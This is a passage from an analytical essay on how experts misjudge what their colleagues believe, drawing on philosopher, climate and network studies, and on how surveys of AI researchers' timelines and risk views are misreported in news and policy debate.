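Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. Some students read an explanation of it and an appeal to be accurate, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, and some received both. The students who saw the percentages made smaller errors on average, about 19 points instead of 22, but their errors correlated with their own opinions as much as before.

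Part of the bias may have come from the choice of population. The true percentages were for American adults in general, and students at one university are not typical of them. A student's own answer was therefore weaker evidence about the population than a random adult's would have been, and the students may not have allowed for this. That would still be a mistake, and AI researchers could easily make it too, by treating themselves as random members of a field that is far more varied than their own part of it.

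The most important result for AI timelines is that the students apparently didn't know how typical their own answers were. The more often someone's answers match the majority's, the more reason they have to project. But the correlation between how typical the students were and how much they projected was 0.003, so the least typical students relied on their own answers as much as everyone else and tended to have the largest bias. If AI researchers do the same, those who expect HLMI in three years or in a hundred will think they are typical about as often as their colleagues in the middle do.

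This test needs many answers from each person, so a single forecast of HLMI is not enough. Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers collected such answers, and an analyst with the individual responses could calculate the correlation for each person, although the broad bands used for predictions would make it less precise. For timelines, AI Impacts could ask people to date several milestones and guess the median date their colleagues gave for each. If researchers weight their own forecasts correctly, their errors about the median should be unrelated to their own dates. If they weight their own forecasts too heavily, they will guess too late a median for the milestones they expect late and too early a median for those they expect soon.

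## How expert communities come to misjudge themselves

AI researchers would not be the first experts to misjudge their own field. When Grace invited blog readers to predict the results of her first survey in 2016, she pointed out that philosophers had tried to predict each other's views and had often been wrong. Climate scientists have since done the same with each other's forecasts, including a forecast of a date.

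### Philosophers predicting philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, asked philosophers to state their positions on thirty questions and, in a metasurvey run at the same time, to predict the survey's results. They targeted 1,974 philosophers from 99 leading departments. Of these, 931 answered the main survey (Bourget and Chalmers, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*), but only 216 attempted the predictions, which took more effort.

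The average prediction was off by about 15 percentage points. The group got the leading view wrong on four questions. For example, it expected 68% of philosophers to call aesthetic value subjective, but 46% did. On three more questions, it expected a near tie, but about 70% of philosophers were on the same side. On another sixteen, it picked the right majority but underestimated its size. Respondents expected 70% of their colleagues to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but 90% said they would. The group came within about one percentage point of the actual figure on only five questions.

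These percentages leave out other answers, such as being undecided or not knowing the subject well enough. Respondents greatly underestimated how common those answers were. Bourget and Chalmers removed them before measuring errors, because the mistake may reflect how people fill in surveys more than it reflects philosophy. The mistake would matter more for AI timelines, because few AI researchers have thought hard about when HLMI will arrive, and someone who assumes that colleagues have settled dates in mind is misjudging them.

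On average, philosophers underestimated the popularity of positions they held by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing positions by 1.4 points. This is only weak evidence against false consensus, because people who guess too close to the middle will underestimate any majority, and most people belong to the majority on most questions.

The trolley question shows how this can happen. Suppose the 90% who would divert the trolley guessed that 72% of philosophers agreed with them, and the 10% who would not guessed that 57% would divert it. The overall average would be about 70%, as in the metasurvey, and the two camps would be 15 points apart, which is a false consensus effect. The majority would have underestimated its own view by 18 points, while the minority, guessing 43% for a view that only 10% held, would have overestimated its own by 33. The average error about one's own view would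 be

0.9 × (−18) + 0.1 × 33 ≈ −13 points

On average, philosophers could underestimate how common their own views are even if each camp gave its own view a higher estimate than the other camp did. Comparing the two camps' guesses on each question would settle whether this happened.

### Climate experts predicting climate experts

The closest parallel to AI timelines is a survey of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report authors. For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) emailed 909 of them in late 2022, and 211 completed the survey. Each made four forecasts, then estimated their peers' average forecast. The five most accurate guessers could each direct $100 to a charity.

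| Forecast | Median forecast | Median guess about peers | Correlation between a person's forecast and guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum warming by 2100 | 2.7 °C | 2.7 °C | 0.62 |
| Chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100 | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Year of net zero CO₂ emissions | 2075 | 2070 | 0.55 |
| CO₂ removed in 2050 (billion tonnes) | 5 | 6 | 0.78 |

As a group, the authors judged the middle of their field well, but individual errors leaned clearly towards the respondent's own view. Authors who expected a late date for net zero tended to think their colleagues did too, and the same was true of those who expected an early date. Wynes and colleagues conclude that people at either end wrongly believe they are close to the average. The same could be true of AI researchers with unusual timelines.

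The correlations show the direction of the error better than its size. They compare rankings, so if every author had started from the same guess about the field and moved it only 4% of the way towards their own forecast, the correlation would have been 1. That shift would be reasonable for someone who knew the views of twenty colleagues. The data are public, so an analyst could estimate the size of the error by calculating how many years an author's guess about peers changes for each ten-year difference in the author's own forecast.

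It also matters which average people have in mind. Wynes and colleagues asked respondents to guess the average response, but compared medians because some answers were extreme. The typical guess for net zero was five years earlier than the median forecast and twenty years earlier than the mean, which was 2090. Forecasts of HLMI have an even longer tail of late dates, so a survey that asks researchers to guess "the average" should specify the mean or the median.

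### Experts judging the public

A third study, *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017), surveyed members of the public in the United States and China, 1,054 scholars of international relations and a little over a hundred congressional staffers. The scholars and staffers estimated what ordinary Americans thought, so the study tests whether expertise protects people from projecting their views onto others. It does not directly measure how well members of a profession know their colleagues' views.

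Expertise apparently doesn't stop people from overestimating how typical their own views are. Scholars who expected the United States to keep its 2014 climate agreement with China gave higher estimates of how much of the public agreed with them than other scholars gave. Among staffers who advise politicians, those who wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide gave higher estimates of public support for regulation than those who did not. Both groups of staffers guessed too low, even though their work gives them a good reason to know what voters want.

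Americans' estimates of public opinion show the same combination of a lean towards one's own view and a shared mistake. In 2015, 64% of Americans expected their country to keep the agreement. Those who expected this thought 59% of the public did too, while the rest thought 40% did. The 19-point gap shows that people leaned towards their own view, and both estimates were too low.

People were much better at describing why others disagreed with them than at estimating how many did. Mildenberger and Tingley asked 1,131 online workers to imagine how a group of colleagues would defend believing, or not believing, in climate change. Believers and disbelievers expected to hear nearly the same arguments. An AI researcher might likewise explain the case for long timelines very well and still have little idea how many colleagues accept it.

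### Colleagues as a sample of the field

People learn what others in their profession think from the members they happen to meet and read. As Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) note in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, people's contacts tend to resemble them. Suppose half of a field expects HLMI by 2045, and 70% of each researcher's contacts share the researcher's view. If researchers judge the field by their contacts, those who expect HLMI by 2045 will estimate that 70% of the field agrees with them, while the rest will estimate that only 30% of the field expects it by then. These estimates are 40 percentage points apart, even though both groups describe the people they know correctly.

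Hiring could easily produce this pattern in AI. A company that says it will soon build AGI is a more attractive employer to people who think that is possible, and its managers may prefer applicants who share the goal. Someone who thinks the project is decades premature has a reason to work elsewhere. Co-authors also choose each other, often because they agree on which problems are worth solving. These are inferences from people's incentives, which don't show how strong the sorting is.

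Wynes and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind and did not find one. The IPCC divides its authors into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it. If the authors' mistakes came from talking mainly to their own group, the groups should have held quite different views. They differed significantly on only one of the four forecasts, the chance of reaching 3 °C, where the medians were 50%, 60% and 40%. Wynes and colleagues therefore think authors were projecting their own opinions onto their peers.

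That is good evidence against one kind of sorting. Within each working group, though, authors could still mix mainly with people who share their outlook, and comparing the groups would not reveal this.

By the same reasoning, regional sorting can explain only limited errors among AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Someone who knew only one of these groups and assumed it represented the whole field would misjudge the average date by less than 11 years. Larger errors would require researchers to sort themselves by something more closely related to their timelines, such as their employer or the opinions themselves.

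### How a minority can look like a majority

Even when people don't sort themselves by opinion, a few prominent people can distort how common a view appears to everyone else. Lerman and colleagues use the term "majority illusion" for cases where most of a person's contacts hold a view that is rare in the network as a whole.

In a hypothetical field of 15 researchers, three are prominent and know each other. Each of the other twelve knows two of the prominent researchers and one ordinary colleague, and the links are spread evenly, so each prominent researcher knows eight of the twelve. Exactly three of the 15 (20%) expect HLMI by 2035. How common this view looks to the others depends on which three hold it.

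| Who expects HLMI by 2035 | Share of early contacts seen by the twelve ordinary researchers | Share seen by the three prominent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The three prominent researchers | 67% for all twelve | 20% |
| Three ordinary researchers with no links to each other | 33% for three of them, 0% for nine | 20% |

(The second row assumes that each prominent researcher knows two of the three.)

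In the first row, every ordinary researcher has three contacts, two of whom expect HLMI by 2035. Anyone who treats these contacts as a fair sample will conclude that two-thirds of the field expects this, when only a fifth does. The prominent researchers, who know ten people each, see the true figure. In the second row the view is just as common, but no researcher finds it held by a majority of their contacts.

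The distortion starts with the fact that people with many contacts appear on many other people's lists of contacts. If p(k) is the share of people who have k contacts, and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts, then the share of all contacts who are people of this kind is

q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩

The prominent researchers make up 20% of the field and have ten contacts each, while the average researcher has 4.4. Prominent researchers therefore account for 10 × 0.2 / 4.4, or about 45%, of all contacts. They make up an even larger share of ordinary researchers' contacts, 67%, because most of their links go to people with few contacts. The illusion is weaker when well-connected people have more links to each other.

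Lerman and colleagues tested this on much larger networks. They simulated networks of 10,000 people, a few of whom had very many contacts, gave 5% of people a trait, and increasingly concentrated it among the well connected. Under the most favourable conditions, 60% to 80% of people saw the trait in more than half of their contacts. They repeated the test with a trait held by 20% of the members of real networks, including political blogs, Twitter users and employees of the energy company Enron who emailed each other. In these networks, the share who saw the trait in more than half of their contacts could reach 60% to 70%.

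An unpopular belief can look common even in a small group. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives the example of a karate club with 34 members. If eight well-placed members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find that at least half of their friends held it.

In all of these cases the investigators chose who held the trait, even when the network was real, so the results show what could happen but not how often it does. The network most like a research field consisted of 9,877 physicists linked by joint papers. It was among the least susceptible, because physicists with many co-authors tend to write with each other.

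Co-authorship may be the wrong network for studying beliefs about AI timelines, though, since researchers can read the forecasts of people they will never work with. Lerman and colleagues kept only pairs of Twitter users who followed each other. This removes nearly all the links between a laboratory head with a million followers and those followers, because the laboratory head does not follow most of them back. If many AI researchers get their impression of the field from a few such accounts, which is a guess, they may be more exposed to the illusion than the physicists were.

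The majority illusion would not produce the pattern Grace noticed in 2016, when most respondents said they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. In the first row of the table, the twelve ordinary researchers hold the typical view but believe most of the field disagrees with them, so they should report more disagreement than there is. An ordinary researcher who adopted the prominent view would instead feel typical while belonging to a small minority.

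The illusion fits better with the language researchers' large overestimate of how many colleagues thought scaling would be enough. Well-known advocates of scaling could have caused that overestimate if they reached far more people than its critics did. The metasurvey included no questions about whom respondents read or talked to, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Silence

Researchers can also misjudge colleagues who keep their opinions to themselves. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 members expect HLMI by 2045, but 40 of those 60 keep quiet because they worry about looking gullible. The other 40 members expect a later date and say so. Anyone who listens to the debate will hear 20 people argue for the early date and 40 against it, and will conclude that a third of the field holds the early view. If half of the 20 then decide they are outnumbered and stop talking, the apparent share drops to a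 fifth, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a spiral of silence. Mildenberger and Tingley cite an experiment on climate attitudes that supports one step of it. People who underestimated how many others shared their concern were less willing to talk about it.

The evidence from climate scientists is weaker. Some scholars have argued that professional norms of restraint lead these scientists to play down alarming results. If so, they should seem more optimistic to their colleagues than they are. Wynes and colleagues found this on two of their four questions. Compared with their peers' median forecasts, respondents guessed that their peers expected net zero five years sooner and a billion tonnes more carbon removal in 2050. The researchers call this weak evidence for the idea. That seems right, because the other two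 questions showed no such difference and respondents could have overestimated their peers' optimism for many other reasons.

In AI, researchers with either short or long timelines could feel pressure to keep quiet. A university researcher with a very short timeline might worry about seeming to believe company advertising, while an employee with a long one might not want to tell a manager whose plans depend on AGI arriving soon. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes online debate about AI risk as increasingly tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". That gives people a motive to keep quiet but doesn't show that they do. Measuring this would require comparing what researchers write in a confidential survey with what the same researchers say in front of colleagues.

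### The same word for different things

Two researchers can talk openly about their forecasts and still misunderstand each other because they define AGI differently. Field's survey defines it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 required only that a system match a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks. A researcher using the first definition and one using the second can both predict "AGI by 2035" and each wrongly assume that the other agrees.

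"Doom" is similarly ambiguous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that some people use it to mean human extinction, others a permanent loss of human control, and others any existential catastrophe. Even "timeline" has a second meaning. The "desired AGI timelines" that Field reports are opinions about when people should build AGI, not forecasts of when they will.

Specialists can misread each other's terms even in a careful questionnaire. A few IPCC authors took "maximum warming" to mean the most warming conceivable, when it meant the highest temperature they expected. Wynes and colleagues compared the answers with the respondents' estimated chances of reaching 3 °C and found that few could have made this mistake. Researchers who hear a colleague's forecast over lunch have no similar way to check what the colleague meant.

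People also infer opinions their colleagues have never stated, and these inferences can fail even when everyone uses words in the same way. The median IPCC author expected net zero in 2075 and warming of 2.7 °C. In the IPCC's scenarios, a net-zero date like that goes with warming of less than 2 °C, so a listener who knew only the author's date might wrongly guess that the author expected a fairly mild outcome.

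### Clusters of opinion among AI experts

Field's survey gives some idea of how opinions in AI group together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and its risks, and said how well they knew several technical terms.

Field identifies two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. They tend to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

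These clusters group beliefs, so they do not show that AI experts form two separate camps. Field linked two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people must hold some beliefs from each cluster. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. A colleague who heard one of these people worry about catastrophe and inferred that they expected AGI soon would probably be wrong.

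The survey also found that about 63% of respondents had never encountered "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may cause much of the scepticism, but it could also be that sceptics see no reason to read about it. In either case, AI experts have read quite different things, which probably gives them different impressions of what researchers in the field think, though the survey data doesn't show this.

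The differences between employers are harder to judge because the groups were small. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86 for the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. All nine published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The averages for industry are consistent with a group of 14, which is too few to tell industry and academia apart on this statement.

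Field did not ask respondents what they thought their colleagues believed, or which colleagues they knew. The results therefore show that opinions differ, but not whether people in each cluster talk mostly to each other, which could mislead them about what the rest of the field believes. Someone with the "tool" outlook may share an office with someone who has the "agent" outlook and hear that view every day.

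AI Impacts could test whether any disagreement about the field's views comes from skewed samples of acquaintances or from projection. It could borrow a question from Galesic and colleagues, who asked people about their acquaintances as well as about the whole country. Respondents would estimate what share of the researchers they know personally expect HLMI by 2045, and then what share of the whole field does. If early and late forecasters reported very different acquaintances, a skewed sample would be a likely cause of their disagreement about the field. If they reported similar acquaintances but still disagreed about the field, projection would be more likely. People may also project their views onto their friends. To check for this, AI Impacts could ask some respondents to guess a co-author's forecast date and compare the guess with the co-author's own answer. It surveys so many authors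 from the same conferences that its respondents must include many pairs of co-authors.

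## Claims about what most researchers believe in public and policy debate

Few people outside AI read surveys of AI researchers, so most learn what the field thinks from news articles, open letters and official reports, which often say what "most AI researchers believe". A survey can fail to support such a claim because the wrong people answered it, because it asked a different question, or because the conclusion does not follow from the answers. All three problems have occurred, both in claims by people who expect advanced AI soon and in claims by people who don't.

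### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He objected to news coverage of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the surveys of AI researchers that Bostrom cited, and he offered a survey of his own.

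AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, emailed the survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are senior people who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. The survey's only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

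| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The poll is good evidence that most fellows did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. Of those who replied, 7.5% expected it, so a majority of all 193 could have expected it only if about four in five of those who didn't reply did. The fellows also seem to have been right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026.

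But the headline was about a threat, which the question did not mention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, had answered "in more than 25 years". Etzioni called anything that distant "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat, using Russell's answer as evidence for a view Russell rejects. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

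Etzioni's position was more moderate than his headline. He told the outlet Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. That could be right even if superintelligence would be dangerous, depending on how long people need to prepare. The poll did not ask about that either.

Making each person choose one answer also hid any chance they gave to earlier dates. Suppose a fellow thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 45% chance of arriving later and a 15% chance of never arriving. They would probably have chosen "in more than 25 years". If all 54 people who chose that answer had held this view, the results would have been identical, but most of the sample would have believed there was a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041.

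Dafoe and Russell's evidence is better, but it also has limits. It comes from Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, which did ask about consequences. More than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe, so many leading researchers took the possibility of harm seriously. However, someone could give that answer while thinking a good outcome far more likely. The 15% also combines two very different outcomes, so it doesn't show how many respondents were worried about extinction in particular.

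The two surveys hardly conflict on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for even human-level AI to become 50% likely, and superintelligence would presumably come later. Dafoe and Russell also compared the results in more detail and found them similar, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group, with which Dafoe was affiliated. Bostrom thought the experts' median forecasts gave too little probability to late dates, and his case for preparing did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

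Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since three quarters of the fellows had chosen a date. That headline would also have been misleading, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data.

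### Three quarters doubt that scaling is enough

Etzioni and Russell later served on a panel of 24 researchers that AAAI's president convened to assess the state of the field. AAAI (2025) published the panel's report in March 2025, along with a survey of the AAAI community that had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% of all respondents were students. In the result that attracted the most attention, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

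TechSpot and other outlets presented the 76% figure as the opinion of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which of the AAAI report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter on hype (*AI Perception vs. Reality*), and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% would be about 110 to 200 people instead of 361. The chapter on physical AI includes a caution about this self-selection.

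Fortune (2025) used the figure to compare two well-known figures in AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026", while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that nobody would reach it "by just scaling up LLMs". Fortune wrote that most academics in the field appeared to support LeCun. This is true of the respondents, if those who answered the AGI question had the same mix of employers as the whole sample. Even if everyone outside academia had doubted scaling, the share of academics who did would have been

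(76 − 33) / 67 ≈ 64%

Whether it is also true of academics who ignored the survey is harder to say.

However, the survey does not show that most academics disagree with Amodei, because they answered a question about method and he was talking about a date. Someone could agree with both men if they thought companies need a new idea and might find it within a year. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll believed that AGI needs a breakthrough but still expected it very soon. Amodei also said only that AGI *could* arrive that early, which someone whose median date is 2040 could say without contradiction.

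In the same report, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which hints at what respondents thought was missing. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, and researchers have studied it since the 1950s. A respondent who thought companies mainly needed to combine it with today's systems might have expected the work to take as little as five years or as long as fifty.

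The Decoder reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about language models achieving AGI. This wording narrows "current approaches" to language models, which is harmless because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will work should also doubt that scaling one of them will. But it also leaves out "scaling up", which matters because a researcher might think that larger language models will fail but that language models with a better form of memory will succeed.

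Other outlets presented the survey in nearly opposite ways. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* called the 76% a "surprising majority", while RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) made the same research sound encouraging. The majority should not have been very surprising, because an even larger majority in the 2022 metasurvey of language researchers had rejected a similar claim about scaling, though their colleagues had expected a much closer split. The optimistic headline is compatible with the answers, since respondents can doubt one route to AGI and still be hopeful about reaching it.

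In a short LessWrong post, van der Weij noted that 77% of surveyed researchers gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The first group may expect AGI just as soon as the second.

Gizmodo's article also shows how two experts can interpret the same survey result in opposite ways. In the chapter on hype, 79% of respondents said that public perceptions of AI do not match the reality of research. Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter, told Gizmodo that the public is too willing to believe the hype. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, said that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems by a year or two. Both men could have been among the 79%. Respondents probably had exaggeration in mind, because many also said that hype drives research, but the 79% figure does not establish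 whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI. Kautz may well be right that most AI researchers underestimate the best systems, though he cited no survey to support this.

### Company leaders and open letters

Company leaders rarely say that most researchers agree with them, but they can leave that impression by being quoted more than anyone else. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complains that companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", and that this influences debates about how AI affects society. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey that found a wide range of opinion among AI researchers. The investigators wrote that this range was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

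Quoting prominent sceptics can mislead people in the same way. A reader who often sees LeCun quoted against Amodei might conclude that the field is divided into two camps of similar size. Journalists have good reason to quote people who disagree, but quoting two people doesn't show how many researchers agree with either of them, or how many hold a view in between.

Open letters show how many people publicly endorsed a claim. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures show that this concern is common enough inside the companies to attract that many people, but not that most employees share it,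 since the proportion depends on how many could have signed.

They also give little information about timelines. One employee might sign because she expects such an acceleration next year, and another because he gives it a 10% chance by 2040. A colleague who agrees with the letter's claims might decline to sign because he objects to one of its demands or worries about a manager's reaction. The same problem would affect a letter from a thousand sceptics.

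The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would make policy depend directly on what researchers believe, because it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone would have to decide whose opinions count and how much agreement is enough. Etzioni polled senior fellows, AAAI surveyed anyone in its community who chose to answer, and AI Impacts emails recent authors at particular conferences. These groups could easily give different answers about safety. Governments would need to choose between them before knowing the results, because otherwise each side would favour the group that agreed with it.

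### Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction

When AI Impacts released its 2023 survey in January 2024, many news outlets reported that researchers thought AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that those headlines came from a question on which half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more. The question covered both extinction and a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

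The headlines were therefore wrong in two ways. They presented the median answer as a shared opinion, although half of the respondents gave that number or a lower one and others gave much higher ones. They also treated two outcomes, human extinction and survival with a permanent loss of control, as one. A respondent who put the first at 1% and the second at 4% would have answered 5%.

The critics in Scientific American were more concerned with the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on its 2025 panel, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect catastrophe. Some questions included an instruction to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

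Assuming HLMI is a legitimate way to ask about its effects, but readers have to keep the assumption in view. If a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and that it would have a 10% chance of being disastrous, the chance of a disaster from HLMI is

0.5 × 0.10 = 5%

A journalist who reported the 10% without its condition would report twice the researcher's actual estimate. Dietterich's complaint is strongest against this kind of reporting and weaker against the questions, because a researcher who thinks HLMI very unlikely can still say what would happen if it were developed.

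Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen, and said that such speculation distracts from urgent problems AI is already causing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do, which would leave a sample that is younger and keener to be heard.

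Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. She and her colleagues pointed out that they had invited more people and added venues in response to earlier criticism of the sample. This partly addresses Mitchell's objection, although the ethics conferences were still missing. It does not address Dietterich's other objection, that few respondents analyze the question carefully before giving a number, because adding respondents makes the average more precise without making any of them better informed.

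Some critics also suspected bias because AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has given a lot of attention to the dangers of AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She also said that she did not know all her colleagues' beliefs about the risk, and that AI Impacts was "more all over the place than people think". If so, the critics had overestimated how much people within this small organisation agreed.

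The magazine's headline also went further than its article. The critics gave reasons why the survey *might* have been biased towards alarm, and the subheading claimed only that. None of them showed that respondents gave higher probabilities than they would have given to neutral questions. An experiment could test this by asking similar researchers about the same outcomes in different words.

### What national security practitioners expect

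There is much less evidence on what policymakers expect from AI than on what researchers expect. The most detailed recent source is the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 national security practitioners and experts, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. The think tank found respondents through professional networks and recommendations from other respondents, so the sample is not representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that it may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

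The median respondent's best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like systems", with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. 63% of respondents expected them by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median date for a transition to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen.

These dates are much earlier than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey. But the researchers answered about a year and a half earlier, and HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The difference may reflect timing and wording as much as any disagreement between the two professions.

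Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' timelines are close to those of the "professional forecasting community", and call this a "consensus on timing". They support the claim with a model from the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general AI", which sounds like a lower standard than human-level intelligence in all domains. They could also have cited the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the report's four authors work. Its superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. The questions differ, but a 15-year gap is hard to call a consensus.

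Summaries of the survey also exaggerated its other results. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the lead investigator describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median probability was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says that "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both of the questions behind the claim, which is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. The full report gives the correct base, but readers of the press release would not know that many of the other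 respondents had said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

### What policymakers think other people believe

According to its foreword, the practitioners' survey was meant to find out what practitioners themselves believe about AI, not what researchers believe. No survey appears to have asked policymakers to estimate AI researchers' timelines. Such a survey would be useful because officials may act on what they think researchers expect, even if they have no forecast of their own. In the climate research described earlier, congressional staffers' estimates of public opinion leaned towards their own views. Their estimates of scientific opinion might lean the same way, but this is only an analogy.

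When asked about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, the practitioners most often said that their colleagues underestimate the speed of progress. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The report describes near-universal agreement on this point among the practitioners, most of whom expected AGI by 2032.

This would be pluralistic ignorance only if the respondents were typical of their profession, and they probably were not. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and they may have been right that colleagues in other jobs were paying less attention. They were also asked to name a gap, which invited criticism. Even so, a few said that leaders *overestimate* what current AI can do, and one thought the community was making both mistakes.

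To decide between these explanations, investigators could ask a random sample of officials from the same departments for their own date and the date they think their median colleague would give. Asking them to estimate the median AI researcher's date as well would provide the missing evidence on how policymakers perceive expert opinion.

Some of the practitioners' comments suggest where distorted impressions could come from. Several said that the government lacks technical staff and depends on AI companies for advice, and one warned that this could make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". An official who hears about AI mainly from the companies selling it might assume that the whole field shares those companies' timelines. But some of these practitioners were very sceptical of company marketing, so they might discount what company researchers say, even when other researchers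 agree with it.

### A safeguard that takes five years to build

Misreporting what researchers believe matters most when a government has to decide whether to start a project that will take years. Many of the practitioners said that the United States cannot test AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Suppose a government wants a laboratory for independent testing, which will take five years to set up and must be ready before HLMI arrives.

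In 2026 the government consults two advisers. Both give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, which is 16 years away. Anna gives a 70% chance that it will arrive between 2038 and 2048, while Ben's 70% range runs from 2032 to 2071. The table shows the chance each would give that HLMI arrives before the laboratory is ready, if their forecasts are log-normal.

| Work starts | Laboratory ready | Anna's chance that HLMI comes first | Ben's chance that HLMI comes first |
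|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | under 0.1% | 12% |
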